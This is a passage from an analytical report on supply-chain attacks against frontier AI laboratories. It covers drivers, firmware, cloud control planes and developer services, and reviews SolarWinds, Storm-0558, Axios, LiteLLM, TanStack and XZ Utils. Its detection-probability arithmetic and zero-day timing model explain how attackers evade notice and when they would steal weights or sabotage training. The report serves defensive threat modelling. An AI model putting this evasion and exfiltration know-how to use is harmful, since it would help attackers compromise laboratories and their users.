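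Nobody has said publicly who those attackers were or what they did with the access. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) keeps a copy of the catalogue entry, which marks use in ransomware campaigns as "Unknown", so the case cannot be classified as a state or a criminal operation. The attackers exploited a flaw in a product that customers had already installed, and there is no sign that they broke into AMI. The case is therefore evidence of how much such firmware controls, but not of how hard it is to compromise its supplier.

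Censys' *July 2 Advisory* explains that this access is so deep because the controller's firmware is outside the control of the server's operating system and has full access to the machine's resources. Security software that runs on the operating system can't easily detect what happens beneath it. A management controller normally handles power, sensors and start-up, not model weights, so an intruder there would still have to get into the main system or the AI chips' memory to copy a model. Disruption is much simpler, since one of the controller's functions is to switch servers off.

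Getting data out may be harder still, because administrators are supposed to keep management controllers on a separate network with no connection to the internet. Some don't, and Censys found MegaRAC login pages that anyone could reach, but a frontier laboratory is more likely than most to keep them separate. A network card's firmware is better placed to send data out because all of the server's traffic passes through the card, but the data must still get past the laboratory's other network equipment.

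Compromising firmware has its clearest advantage when defenders reinstall a server's operating system. Firmware is stored in the hardware component, so it survives a disk wipe. Administrators often reinstall through the management controller, so an intruder in the controller could still have access during the reinstall. To remove him, they would have to replace the part or rewrite its firmware by a route he does not control. Only tampering with the chip itself gives deeper access. Thiergart and colleagues note that someone who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass every other protection, but this requires access to a factory, which tampering with firmware may not.

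### Cloud control planes

A cloud control plane creates the machines a laboratory rents, so an attacker who controls it does not have to break into them. Anyone with full administrator's rights to a customer's account can usually open its storage, copy its disks, start new machines and decide who else may do so. Encryption is a weak obstacle if the provider also manages the keys. An intruder may never need to read weights in use, because the laboratory regularly saves copies of a model during training and keeps the finished version in storage.

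Microsoft's Entra ID decides who may log in to Microsoft's cloud and with what rights. Each organisation has its own closed section of the service, called a tenant. In July 2025, Dirk-jan Mollema, founder of the firm Outsider Security, found a flaw that could have let him act as any user in any other organisation's tenant. The Stack quotes him as writing that it "could have allowed me to compromise every Entra ID tenant in the world". Mollema explains in *One Token to rule them all* that an attacker could have made any change open to a Global Administrator, the role with the widest rights. The attacker could have taken over or created accounts, given them any permission and extended the access to Microsoft 365 and the Azure cloud.

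Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, and Microsoft issued a worldwide fix within three days. Hackread's *Microsoft Fixed Entra ID Vulnerability Allowing Global Admin Impersonation* adds that Microsoft found no evidence of exploitation in its own records, so this too counts as a research finding. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft added further safeguards by August 6 and published its notice of the flaw on September 4, telling customers they did not need to act. Customers could not have fixed the flaw themselves because it was in Microsoft's systems. If an attacker had used the flaw to create accounts, the fix alone would not have removed them.

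A state attacker gained similar but narrower access with a stolen Microsoft signing key. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how a group called Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals in May and June 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body that investigated major cyber incidents, wrote the review and assesses the group as affiliated with the Chinese government. Microsoft used the key to sign the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. With it, the group could make its own tokens, which Microsoft's mail service accepted.

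The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. A second flaw made the service accept it for organisations' accounts too, which according to the board gave the group full access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world". The group used this access selectively. It opened mailboxes including those of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department noticed the intrusion in mid-June and told Microsoft.

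The group did not need a hidden connection, because a mail service delivers mail to anyone with a valid token. Similarly, an attacker with valid rights to cloud storage can copy files from one account to another inside the provider's network. Large transfers are routine there, and they do not pass through the laboratory's own network equipment.

Even if the 22 organisations had wiped and reinstalled every computer they owned, the key would still have opened their mailboxes. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing such keys altogether after the manual process caused a major outage. The group kept its access until Microsoft cancelled the key on June 24, 2023. It turned to phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords) almost immediately, which suggests it had no other way back in.

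The board describes access to email, not control of rented machines, so the access the group is known to have had would have exposed an AI laboratory's discussions of its methods but not its models. The board could not establish how much else the group took, and whether the group had obtained other keys remained unknown. Microsoft pursued 46 hypotheses but did not know how or when the key was stolen. It believed the theft was probably connected with a 2021 intrusion into its corporate network, though it produced no specific evidence. That intrusion involved an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft had bought in 2020. Microsoft thinks the group had compromised his device before the purchase. If so, Microsoft bought a company that had already been breached, much as Avast did with Piriform.

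During the 2021 intrusion, the group looked for documents about identity systems and Azure management. Google has linked at least one entity tied to the group with the attackers behind Operation Aurora, the 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies, and with the 2011 theft of secret keys for RSA's SecurID login devices. If these links are right, people working for one state have spent well over a decade seeking control over who can log in.

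### Developer services

Of the five classes, developer SaaS usually gives the least direct access to the weights. A repository or chat service does none of the computation in a training run and seldom needs to store a large model. It holds code, test results, design discussions and, often against good practice, credentials. The laboratory has already sent this material to the supplier, so an intruder at the supplier does not have to extract it from the laboratory.

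The May 2026 attack on TanStack, a set of open-source libraries for building web applications, shows how much access an attacker can gain through developers' tools. Developers download TanStack rather than use it as an online service, but the attackers abused its automated publishing system to target developers' credentials for online services. Mint reports that they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, designed to steal access keys for GitHub, cloud platforms, package registries and automated build systems.

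OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) states that the malicious code reached two employees' devices. The attackers used those devices to access some of the internal code repositories the two employees could open, and took a limited amount of credential material. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached production systems, customer data or intellectual property, or altered its software. This is the company's own account, though it hired an outside firm to help with the investigation.

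The repositories also contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its Windows, macOS and iOS applications. Operating systems use these certificates to recognise a program as genuine, so a thief might have been able to pass off malicious software as an OpenAI product. The laboratory would then have become a supplier through which someone could attack its users. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates.

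OpenAI isolated the two devices, ended user sessions and replaced all the credentials in the affected repositories. It delayed cancelling the certificates because immediate cancellation could have stopped users of its Mac applications from installing or opening them. Meanwhile, it blocked Apple's approval of new software signed with the old certificate and gave users until June 12, a month after its announcement, to update. Microsoft's signing key also stayed valid past its planned retirement because replacing keys had proved disruptive. In both cases, the stolen material could have remained usable after the intrusion ended because so much else relied on it.

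The attackers were criminals, whom The Hacker News (2026) identifies as a group called TeamPCP. The group offered to sell what it claimed was about five gigabytes of internal source code from the French developer Mistral AI for $25,000. Mistral confirmed that the attack affected one developer's device and led to the release of tampered versions of software its customers use, but it saw no evidence that its infrastructure was breached. States use the same approach. In March 2026, a North Korean group compromised another JavaScript library, Axios, which OpenAI's process for signing Mac applications then downloaded.

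An intruder in a developer service can also try to add to the training code in a laboratory's repository. If the change gets past reviewers and tests, the laboratory itself will install it on machines that the service cannot reach. The intruder cannot directly alter the results of a calculation. Reinstalling the servers will not remove the change, because each new installation will fetch the code from the same repository.

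### When deep access is of little use

Deep control of one machine and the ability to reach others are separate advantages. An attacker who controls a training server's firmware may be able to do anything on that server and still have no way to get a terabyte of data out of the building. A developer's account may give no control over any important machine, but it may hold a key to a repository that contains a key to the cloud account where the weights are stored. In the TanStack attack, the attackers got from two ordinary work devices to internal code, and from there to signing certificates. OpenAI's description of the attack suggests that they went no further, but they had already crossed several systems without gaining deep control of a server.

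The malicious code in both the PyTorch and TanStack cases collected credentials and did not try to copy a model. Credentials are small enough to send out over almost any connection, and they let an attacker enter other systems as a legitimate user. These cases slightly overstate the appeal of credentials, because criminals want things they can use or sell quickly, and a state with years to spend may choose differently.

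An attacker who uses one stolen credential to get the next also needs a network connection to the weights. If a laboratory keeps its weights on an isolated network, as Thiergart and colleagues recommend, a stolen cloud key may not let the attacker reach them. Drivers and firmware would still run inside that network because the chips cannot work without them. Deep access through them then becomes more valuable, although it still doesn't give the attacker a way to get the weights out.

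A saboteur does not need an outbound connection. Tampered firmware can stop a thousand servers on a set date without sending any data out, and a driver can introduce small errors into a calculation without doing so either. An attacker seeking algorithmic insights does need a connection, but a slow one is enough to take code and discussions, and he does not need access to the chips.

The table covers the case where the attacker fully controls the product and the laboratory has set it up in the usual way. The answers are judgements based on how the products work and on the published cases.

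| Class | Read weights in use? | Change code or results? | Send data out? | Survive a reinstall? | Published case | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Yes, within its own program | Yes, both | Only if the machine has a connection | No, but it returns with the same release | PyTorch nightly build, 2022 | The package's creator, who denied malicious intent |
| Driver | Yes, for any program on the machine | Yes, both | Only if the machine has a connection | No, but it returns with the same release | NVIDIA Container Toolkit, 2025 | Researchers |
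| Firmware | Chip firmware: yes. Management controller: only indirectly | Yes, both | Often not | Yes | AMI MegaRAC, 2025 | Unknown attackers |
| Cloud control plane | Usually, and it can copy stored weights | Yes, both | Yes, by ordinary transfers | Yes, until someone withdraws the access | Microsoft signing key, 2023; Entra ID, 2025 | A state (signing key); a researcher (Entra ID) |
| Developer SaaS | No, except through stolen credentials | Code: yes. Results: only through code | Yes, the supplier already holds the data | Yes, through altered code and credentials nobody has replaced | TanStack, 2026 | Criminals |

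## How likely an attack is to be noticed

How long an attacker keeps his access to a laboratory depends on what the defenders have worked out. Accounts of an attack often treat three events as one. Discovery is when a victim realises that someone has broken in. Recognition is when somebody establishes that a supplier's product or service was the way in. Attribution is when investigators connect the attack with a particular group or government.

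Discovery, recognition and attribution harm the attacker in different ways. A laboratory that discovers an intruder can remove him from its own network, but if it believes he used a stolen password, it will keep installing the supplier's updates, and the supplier's other customers will not learn of the attack. Recognition that he came in through the supplier threatens the whole operation, because the supplier can withdraw the product and warn everyone who has it. Attribution can bring sanctions or indictments, but it does not take away the attacker's access. These events can happen in a different order, as they did in the SolarWinds case.

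### SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that administrators use to monitor their networks. According to SolarWinds' *An investigative update of the cyberattack*, intruders had been in its systems for at least nine months when they tested, in October 2019, whether they could insert code into Orion. They then added a backdoor, a hidden way in that investigators named SUNBURST, to versions that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020.

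The intruders tampered with the automated process that turns Orion's source code into a finished program, without changing the source code itself. SolarWinds' chief executive, Ramakrishna (2021), told the Senate that they had designed their tool to avoid making the company's own developers suspicious. SolarWinds signed the result like any other update. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) explains that the backdoor then did nothing for up to two weeks and disguised its messages as Orion's normal traffic.

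Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version. Some never installed it, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the attackers. SolarWinds estimates, from a sample of records of internet address lookups, that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 customers. Other counts are similar. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, said in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2021) that Microsoft had identified about 60 victims and that the government reportedly knew of about 100.

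At least three organisations noticed something odd before anyone understood what had happened. One was the US Justice Department, according to *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023), which draws on reporting by Wired. In late May 2020 the department saw a server with a trial copy of Orion communicating with an unfamiliar system. It called in Mandiant, which belonged to FireEye, and later SolarWinds. SolarWinds' engineers searched their code for a flaw and found none, probably in part because the attackers had not changed the source code. The investigators and SolarWinds stopped corresponding in July, and the department bought Orion in August.

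The security firm Volexity came close at about the same time, when it investigated a break-in at a think tank in June and July 2020 and concluded that the Orion server was the likely source. But SecurityWeek quotes Volexity as saying it did not fully understand how the breach had occurred and so could not report it to SolarWinds. The security company Palo Alto Networks noticed anomalous activity connected with its own Orion server that September, according to press reports quoted by ReversingLabs. Someone at the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, may also have scanned the file containing the backdoor in August, though Krebs on Security (2021) could not find out what the agency did about it.

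FireEye, one of the hacked customers, discovered the intrusion in late November through an alert. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, recalls that someone had registered a second phone to receive login codes for an employee's account. Employees often register a second phone when a popular new model comes out, but FireEye asked the employee, who had not registered it. The company put about 100 people on the investigation. They soon suspected a foreign intelligence service, because the attackers went after specific people and information and used methods FireEye had not seen before. On December 8, FireEye announced that it believed a state had attacked it, although it still didn't know how the attackers had got in.

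After the announcement, the investigators exhausted almost every other lead. The earliest sign of the intrusion was on an Orion server, so they took the Orion software apart. The update contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them executable, and the investigators had more than a million lines of assembly code, the instructions that a processor runs, to go through. Mandia told the senators that this was "the last place you'd look for an intrusion". FireEye informed SolarWinds on December 12 and published its findings the next day.

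SolarWinds had signed the first known tampered file on March 24, so the altered update had been circulating for more than eight months when FireEye recognised the route. The intruders had been inside SolarWinds for nearly two years. FireEye then worked with Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy to switch SUNBURST off at every customer, using a feature in the backdoor's own code. This did not remove the attackers from networks they had already entered. They had first sought keys and passwords, and routinely deleted the backdoor once they could log in like employees.

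The SolarWinds attackers were probably discovered partly because they broke into FireEye, a company that investigates intrusions. Insurance Journal's *SolarWinds Attackers Focused on Cyber and Tech Firms* says they might otherwise have remained undetected in government networks. Few of their other victims could have investigated the breach as FireEye did.

Attribution took longer. The Record reports that the first formal US statement called Russia only the "likely" culprit. In April 2021 the US and UK governments attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, according to MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise*, and the United States imposed sanctions. FireEye's analysts did not classify the attackers as APT29, their name for a group they already knew, until May 2022. WHYY's *A 'worst nightmare' cyberattack* reports that the attackers had removed their traces so thoroughly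 that investigators could not prove who they were, and that Russia denied involvement. The governments' confidence may rest on unpublished intelligence.

### Two attacks that lasted hours

In March 2026 an attacker took over the account of a maintainer of Axios, a JavaScript library that helps programs exchange data over the web, and published two malicious releases. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) dates the attack to the roughly three hours between 00:21 and 03:20 UTC on March 31. Developers typically download the affected packages more than 100 million and 83 million times a week. The malicious program tried to delete itself after installing a backdoor, but the attack did not stay secret for long.

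The attack was discovered, recognised and attributed within a day. Larsen and colleagues at Google published their report on March 31 and attributed the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated group with links to North Korea. They recognised the backdoor as a new version of one the group had used before, and traced a connection to the attackers' server from a network address the group had also used. These two kinds of evidence make the attribution firmer than the one in the CCleaner case, which relied heavily on shared code and tools. The attribution was quick because the attackers had reused their tools and infrastructure, whereas the SolarWinds attackers set up separate infrastructure for many of their victims.

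The attack on LiteLLM that October was even shorter, and nobody has publicly identified the attacker. LiteLLM is an open-source program that developers use to send requests to many AI models. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the sequence. In May, LiteLLM's developers accidentally published a master key to one of their internal tools. They noticed and removed it, but did not cancel it. The attacker used the key on October 10 to gain control of all the project's repositories, and on October 21, at about 11:40 UTC, published a malicious version on PyPI, the main public site for Python packages. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it at 12:06, and PyPI blocked it at 13:23.

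*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads of the package in that period. That is more than twice the number of customers who downloaded the altered Orion over several months, although one organisation may download a package many times. No affected organisation has publicly confirmed a breach. Wiz thinks the attacker's behaviour fits that of criminals who run AI services on other people's accounts. TeamPCP, the criminal group behind the TanStack attack, had compromised LiteLLM in March, but nobody has publicly connected the group with the October release.

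Until an attacker publishes a tampered product, only the supplier is likely to notice the attack, because customers and outside researchers can't inspect the supplier's private systems. The LiteLLM attacker spent 11 days inside the project, apparently unnoticed, but an outsider reported the attack within half an hour of the tampered release. The SolarWinds intruders were also safest from detection before they released anything.

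### What an attacker can do in a few hours

A malicious release can steal credentials even if it is available for only a few hours, because it can collect them as soon as someone installs it and send them out in seconds. The thief can still use them after the release is removed. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the LiteLLM attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to, although PyPI had blocked the package more than two hours earlier. The owners had to replace every credential that the infected computer could reach, and any they missed might still work. Larsen and colleagues warn that attacks like these may have put hundreds of thousands of stolen secrets into circulation, which others could use to attack further suppliers.

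Slow collection needs more time partly because a terabyte of weights would take months to send over a slow hidden connection. A connection of one gigabit a second would move it in a little over two hours, but a laboratory's monitoring should catch a transfer of that size from a guarded machine. The spy may also want material that doesn't exist yet, such as next year's training method or an unreleased model, and would need to have access when the laboratory produces it.

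Avoiding notice also takes an attacker time. SUNBURST waited for up to two weeks, many times longer than the Axios and LiteLLM releases stayed online. Even a laboratory that delayed installing new releases as a precaution could easily have installed an Orion update that stayed available for months.

### More customers, more witnesses

The more customers an attack reaches, the more likely it is that someone will notice it. Suppose each affected customer independently has a chance *p* of noticing the attack in any given month. The chance that at least one of *n* customers notices within *t* months is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*).

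Suppose *p*, the chance that a given customer notices the attack in a given month, is 0.5 percent, a figure invented for the example. Over six months, a single customer has a 3 percent chance of noticing, and the chance that at least one of 20 customers notices is about 45 percent. With 2,000 customers, the chance is above 99.9 percent after one month. A state that wants to reach five laboratories would therefore run a much greater risk of discovery with a product that has thousands of users than with one that has 20, without reaching any more of its targets.

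The SolarWinds attack gives a rough check on the invented figure. Fewer than 100 customers were hacked over less than nine months, which is at most 900 customer-months. If the Justice Department, the think tank, Palo Alto Networks and FireEye were all among them, at least four victims noticed something, a rate of at least 0.4 percent per customer per month. But only FireEye recognised that the update was malicious, so the rate of recognition was about 0.1 percent. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 20 customers would recognise the route within six months is only 11 percent. One case is too little to settle either rate, and some of these victims were unusually capable.

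The same calculation is badly wrong when applied to everyone who downloaded the update. If each of those 18,000 customers had a 0.5 percent chance of noticing, somebody should have noticed almost at once. Most had little to notice, because the attackers left them alone after the initial infection. Selective activation therefore brings the number of effective witnesses closer to the number of customers the attacker exploits. The number remains somewhat higher because anyone who receives the product can analyze it, as the researcher who reported LiteLLM's malicious release evidently did.

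The independence assumption is also wrong because customers share defences. Many run the same few security programs, and an attacker can test his code against them before releasing it. SUNBURST checked for a list of security tools and, where it found any, stayed inactive or tried to disable them. Suppose an attack has an even chance of evading every common tool, in which case nobody notices it, and that otherwise each customer has a 1 percent chance of noticing it each month. The average is still 0.5 percent a month, but the chance that at least one of 20 customers notices within six months falls from 45 to 35 percent. Even 2,000 customers can never raise it above 50 percent, however long they wait.

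Customers also differ in how good they are at noticing attacks. If five laboratories each had a 5 percent chance of noticing in any month, the chance that at least one noticed within six months would be 79 percent, far higher than for 20 ordinary customers with a 0.5 percent monthly chance each. Frontier laboratories employ capable security teams, so a supplier that serves only them may be riskier for an attacker than its short customer list suggests. But those teams also have more systems to watch than most.

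Whether customers share evidence matters as much as how much each of them sees. In 2020 the Justice Department, Volexity and Palo Alto Networks each had some of the evidence, but not enough on its own. If they had shared it in September, they might have recognised the common factor two months before FireEye received its alert. Mandia argues that companies keep such evidence private because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity. Frontier laboratories have similar reasons to stay silent, and they also compete with each other.

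### Who can inspect each supplier's product

*Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2023) notes that intrusions through a supplier can be hard for the software's users to detect. How hard depends on what those users can examine. The table's entries are judgements based on how each kind of product normally reaches its users.

| Class | What the supplier can inspect | What customers can inspect | What outside researchers can inspect |
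|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Source code, proposed changes, release records | Source code and finished package | The same as customers |
| Driver | Source code, build system, signing records | Finished program and its behaviour; source code for some parts | The same as customers, if they have the hardware |
| Firmware | Source code, build system, signing records | Often only a version number, unless they use special tools | Published updates, and parts they buy |
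| Cloud control plane | Internal systems and records of all customers' activity | The activity records the provider gives them | Very little beyond their own accounts |
| Developer SaaS | Internal systems and access records | Their own account records and code history | Very little beyond their own accounts |

Frameworks have the most potential inspectors. A researcher with no connection to LiteLLM could download the new release and examine it within minutes. Access to source code also helps people find flaws sooner, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Its example is the Linux developers who in 2021 caught University of Minnesota researchers proposing changes with deliberate security flaws. But GitHub had more than 200 million public repositories in 2022, up from 46,000 in 2009, and most surely get little attention. The malicious PyTorch component of 2022 stayed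 available for about five days, over Christmas.

To check a driver, an outsider must often reverse-engineer the finished program, as FireEye did with Orion. Many people own NVIDIA chips and could try this, but few have the skill, and fewer have a reason to spend weeks on a properly signed update. Customers could more easily notice a tampered driver's behaviour, such as contacting an unfamiliar address. They would be less likely to notice if it only introduced small errors into a calculation, because training runs go wrong for many innocent reasons.

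A cloud provider can compare activity across thousands of customers, which no customer can do. Microsoft identified roughly 60 customers hit by the SolarWinds attack this way, though its president, Brad Smith, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that Microsoft could see the attack only once it reached customers' cloud services. He concluded that more organisations should move to the cloud, which would benefit Microsoft commercially. Moving would help less against an intruder in the provider's own systems, because customers would then depend on the provider's vigilance and on whatever records it shares with them. Those records can be enough for a customer to notice an intrusion, as the State Department did with Storm-0558.

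Developer services have a similar weakness, but laboratories keep their own copies of their code and can see unexpected changes in it. They are much less likely to notice an intruder at the supplier who reads the code without changing it. The LiteLLM attacker also deleted records of his activity on GitHub within minutes, so later investigators would have found less evidence.

Governments can notice an attack on a supplier whose products they use, and their intelligence services may learn of it by spying on the attackers. Neither was enough in 2020. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate hearing, pointed out that the US government's multibillion-dollar cybersecurity apparatus had not detected the operation. Six federal agencies later said they had not kept enough data to work out what had happened on their networks, according to a government audit quoted by House Oversight Committee Democrats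 (2022). Governments are more useful for identifying the attacker, because they can combine technical evidence with intelligence that companies don't have.

### Are firmware implants rare or only rarely found?

Public reports of malicious code in firmware are scarce. This may be because states seldom use it, or because almost nobody looks for it. The number of reports doesn't show which is true, because it depends on both how many implants exist and how likely investigators are to find each one. For example, a hypothetical ten reported implants could mean 20 in use if investigators find half of them, or 1,000 if they find one in a hundred.

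Few people probably look for tampering in firmware. Security software detects little below the operating system, and investigators start with the most likely explanations. Even with about 100 people investigating, FireEye examined Orion's code only after exhausting nearly every other lead, and Orion was an ordinary program that any customer could copy and study. An investigator would probably examine a network card's firmware even later, if at all. Many victims would wipe the server, see no further trouble and close the case.

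But firmware implants may well be rare too. Firmware differs between models of hardware, so an implant made for one may not work on another, and a mistake can stop a server from starting, which brings a technician to inspect it. States have also had easier ways in: the SolarWinds and Storm-0558 attackers read the email they wanted without any known use of firmware. This second reason is less reassuring for a laboratory that has closed the easier routes.

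More inspection would help settle the question, but the right method depends on where the tampering happened. If someone altered the firmware after it left the factory, a laboratory can find the change by comparing the installed copy with the manufacturer's official one. If the attacker tampered with the official release itself, the two copies will match, so someone has to reverse-engineer the firmware. Any one machine is enough for this, and a researcher could buy the same part and study it years later.

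A few altered machines in a large cluster are especially hard to find. Suppose ten out of 100,000 servers carry an implant that a full examination always reveals. A laboratory choosing servers at random would have to examine about 6,700 to have an even chance of finding an implant.

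## What an attack costs and uses up

A state that attacks a supplier pays for staff, research and access to the supplier whether or not the attack succeeds. If defenders discover the attack, the state also loses capabilities it could have used again, such as zero-days and footholds. If they work out who was responsible, the state may face political consequences, such as sanctions or retaliation.

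A state deciding whether to attack should ignore the money it has already spent on staff and research, because it cannot get that money back. It should consider the possible loss of a zero-day, which it could have saved for another target. The SolarWinds attackers had paid for nearly two years of work inside the company by the time FireEye made their backdoor worthless, and the US imposed sanctions four months later.

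The political consequences of an attack are the hardest to estimate. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) describes two effects of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The worm broke a precedent against using cyberattacks for industrial sabotage, and it alerted operators of critical infrastructure everywhere to the danger. Its makers may not have weighed these effects properly because they didn't expect the code to escape. Espionage seems to have milder consequences. The United States complained to China about industrial spying at the highest level in 2013, and Chinese groups have kept spying since. A state that stole from an AI laboratory might expect similar complaints, but one that shut down several laboratories in a crisis would risk a much stronger response.

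### The price of one more attack

States reuse what they already have, so an attack usually costs them less than the price of its parts, such as the $500,000 RAND gives as an example for a flaw in the Chrome browser. A state pays only the marginal cost of one more operation. If a set of tools costs $10 million to develop and is used in 20 operations, development costs average $500,000 per operation, but a twenty-first operation adds only the cost of the people who run it.

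The fixed investment can be very large. RAND cites a 2020 US Defense Department budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations and another $2.6 billion for training. For North Korea, it cites estimates of $400 million to $800 million. But reuse can make an attack easier to attribute, as it did for Larsen and colleagues with the Axios attack.

Even when a state already has a zero-day, using it against one target may prevent the state from using it against another. This matters more if the state's stock is small. Fortune (2016) reported that the researcher Jason Healey estimated the NSA held only dozens of exploitable flaws, although most of his audience of hackers had guessed hundreds. Healey (2022) estimates that the US government probably keeps fewer than ten new zero-days a year. These are an outsider's estimates for one country, and the first is a decade old. If they are roughly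 right, even a leading cyber power has to choose carefully which targets to use a zero-day against.

### When to use a capability

Axelrod and Iliev built a mathematical model of this choice. In their model, a "resource" is any way of exploiting a weakness in a target's systems, including a person on the inside. Its stealth, *S*, is the probability that it will still work next year if the attacker uses it now, and its persistence, *P*, is the same probability if the attacker doesn't. The attacker knows the current stakes, *s*, but only the odds of future stakes, and therefore chooses a threshold, *T*, and uses the resource whenever *s* reaches it.

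If *G*(*T*) is his average gain when he acts and *w* discounts future gains, the value of the resource, *V*, is:

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × [*G*(*T*) + *wSV*] + [1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)] × *wPV*

The first part covers years when he uses the resource, gains something and may still have it afterwards. The second covers years when he waits. Solving for *V* gives:

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *G*(*T*) ÷ [1 − *wP* + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *w*(*P* − *S*)]

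Suppose a state has found a flaw in an AI chip's driver. The flaw has a persistence of 0.8 and a stealth of 0.4, and a gain next year is worth 0.9 of the same gain today. The stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, as in Axelrod and Iliev's own example. If the state acts only when the stakes are 5 or 6, it acts in a third of years and gains 5.5 on average, so the flaw is worth 4.58. If it acts every year, the flaw is worth 5.47. The best policy is to act at 3 or more, which gives:

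*V* = (2/3 × 4.5) ÷ [0.28 + (2/3 × 0.36)] = 3 ÷ 0.52 = 5.77

The same result follows from what the state gives up by acting. Using the flaw lowers its chance of survival by 0.4, which reduces expected future value by 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1. The state should therefore act when the stakes are above about 2.1.

Axelrod and Iliev use stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 to represent the fact that a few events in international affairs matter far more than the rest. With these stakes and the same persistence, a stealth of 0.7, which might suit quiet theft from a few chosen machines, gives a threshold of 4. A stealth of 0.1, which might suit an open shutdown, gives a threshold of 16. A state with access to a driver would therefore steal through it on most occasions but save a shutdown for a serious crisis, so a long period without disruption is poor evidence that nobody can cause it.

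Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet. The worm relied on four zero-days, which gave it low persistence. If each flaw had a 90 percent chance of lasting a year, the chance of all four lasting would have been only 66 percent. Its designers made it stealthy, and it escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were high because a delay was worth most before Iran could build a nuclear weapon. In the model, all three conditions favor early use, and Stuxnet was apparently used early. The worm disabled about 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges and probably delayed Iran by about six months.

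The match only weakly supports the model, because Axelrod and Iliev judged persistence, stealth and stakes after the operation had become public. But the arithmetic of the four zero-days also applies to suppliers. If an attack needs a foothold at the supplier, a way past its checks and a flaw at the laboratory, it becomes less likely to work each year the state waits, because any of the three may disappear.

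### How long a stored flaw lasts

The best public data on persistence come from the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017). Ablon and Bogart obtained records from 2002 to 2016 of more than 200 zero-day exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) from a private research group they call BUSBY. More than half of the flaws were still publicly unknown when the data ended.

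Exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after the group found the flaw, and the true average is likely between 5.4 and 8.8 years. A quarter of them lasted about a year and a half or less, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that reliably predicted how long an exploit would last, though they may have had too few cases to detect one. Exploits bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, which gives a state a reason to develop its own.

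They also found that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in the group's stock in a typical year. The figure was under 1 percent over 90 days and 40 percent over the full 14 years. New flaws seem to have been at greater risk, because those that outsiders found were often disclosed within the first year. If a quarter of new exploits fail within 1.5 years at a steady rate, about 83 percent survive the first year, close to the persistence of 0.8 in the driver example.

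Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the study's data are few and may be unusual because they come from a single source. It also notes that the study measures how often flaws become public, whereas critics of government stockpiles worry that rival agencies will find the same flaws in secret. This second limit matters less here because a state can still use a stored flaw after a rival secretly finds it, at least until someone notices the rival's attacks. But the state usually loses the flaw once the supplier learns of it and customers install the fix.

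### A lost identity and a stolen codebase

An attacker can take years to gain a position of trust and lose it in a day. XZ Utils is a set of open-source compression tools included in most versions of Linux. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful changes to its maintainer, Lasse Collin. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same operation, complained that Collin worked too slowly and urged him to accept help. By 2023, Tan could publish new versions. In February 2024, Tan released one with a backdoor that would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected servers.

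Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins to a test machine were taking about half a second longer. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils and disclosed it on March 29, 2024, five weeks after the backdoored version was released. It had reached mainly test versions of Linux. GitHub suspended Tan's account, and other projects searched for changes he had contributed to them. No government has officially attributed the operation. Many researchers suspect a state because of the patience required, but a small criminal group could also have supported one part-time contributor for that long.

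The operation probably cost little money, because one or two people could have done most of the work. The main requirement was nearly two and a half years of building trust, which a larger budget could not have shortened much. Its discovery made the same approach harder for anyone else, because maintainers of other projects became more suspicious of helpful strangers.

The attacker that broke into F5 still had what it had stolen after it was discovered. F5 makes BIG-IP, equipment that manages traffic to large organisations' applications. In October 2025, it disclosed that a highly sophisticated state-backed intruder, which it did not name, had kept long-term access to its systems and taken part of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. F5 found no evidence that anyone had altered its software.

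F5 removed the intruder and issued fixes, so the attacker lost access and the information about known flaws soon began to lose value. But F5 cannot recall the source code, which the attacker can search for new flaws for as long as customers run products built from it. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar purpose for a 2025 espionage campaign that Google links to China. The operators targeted technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code and development documents, which they could use to find new flaws in the companies' products. The paper presents this as a possibility and reports no use of such a flaw.

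### What discovery would destroy in each class

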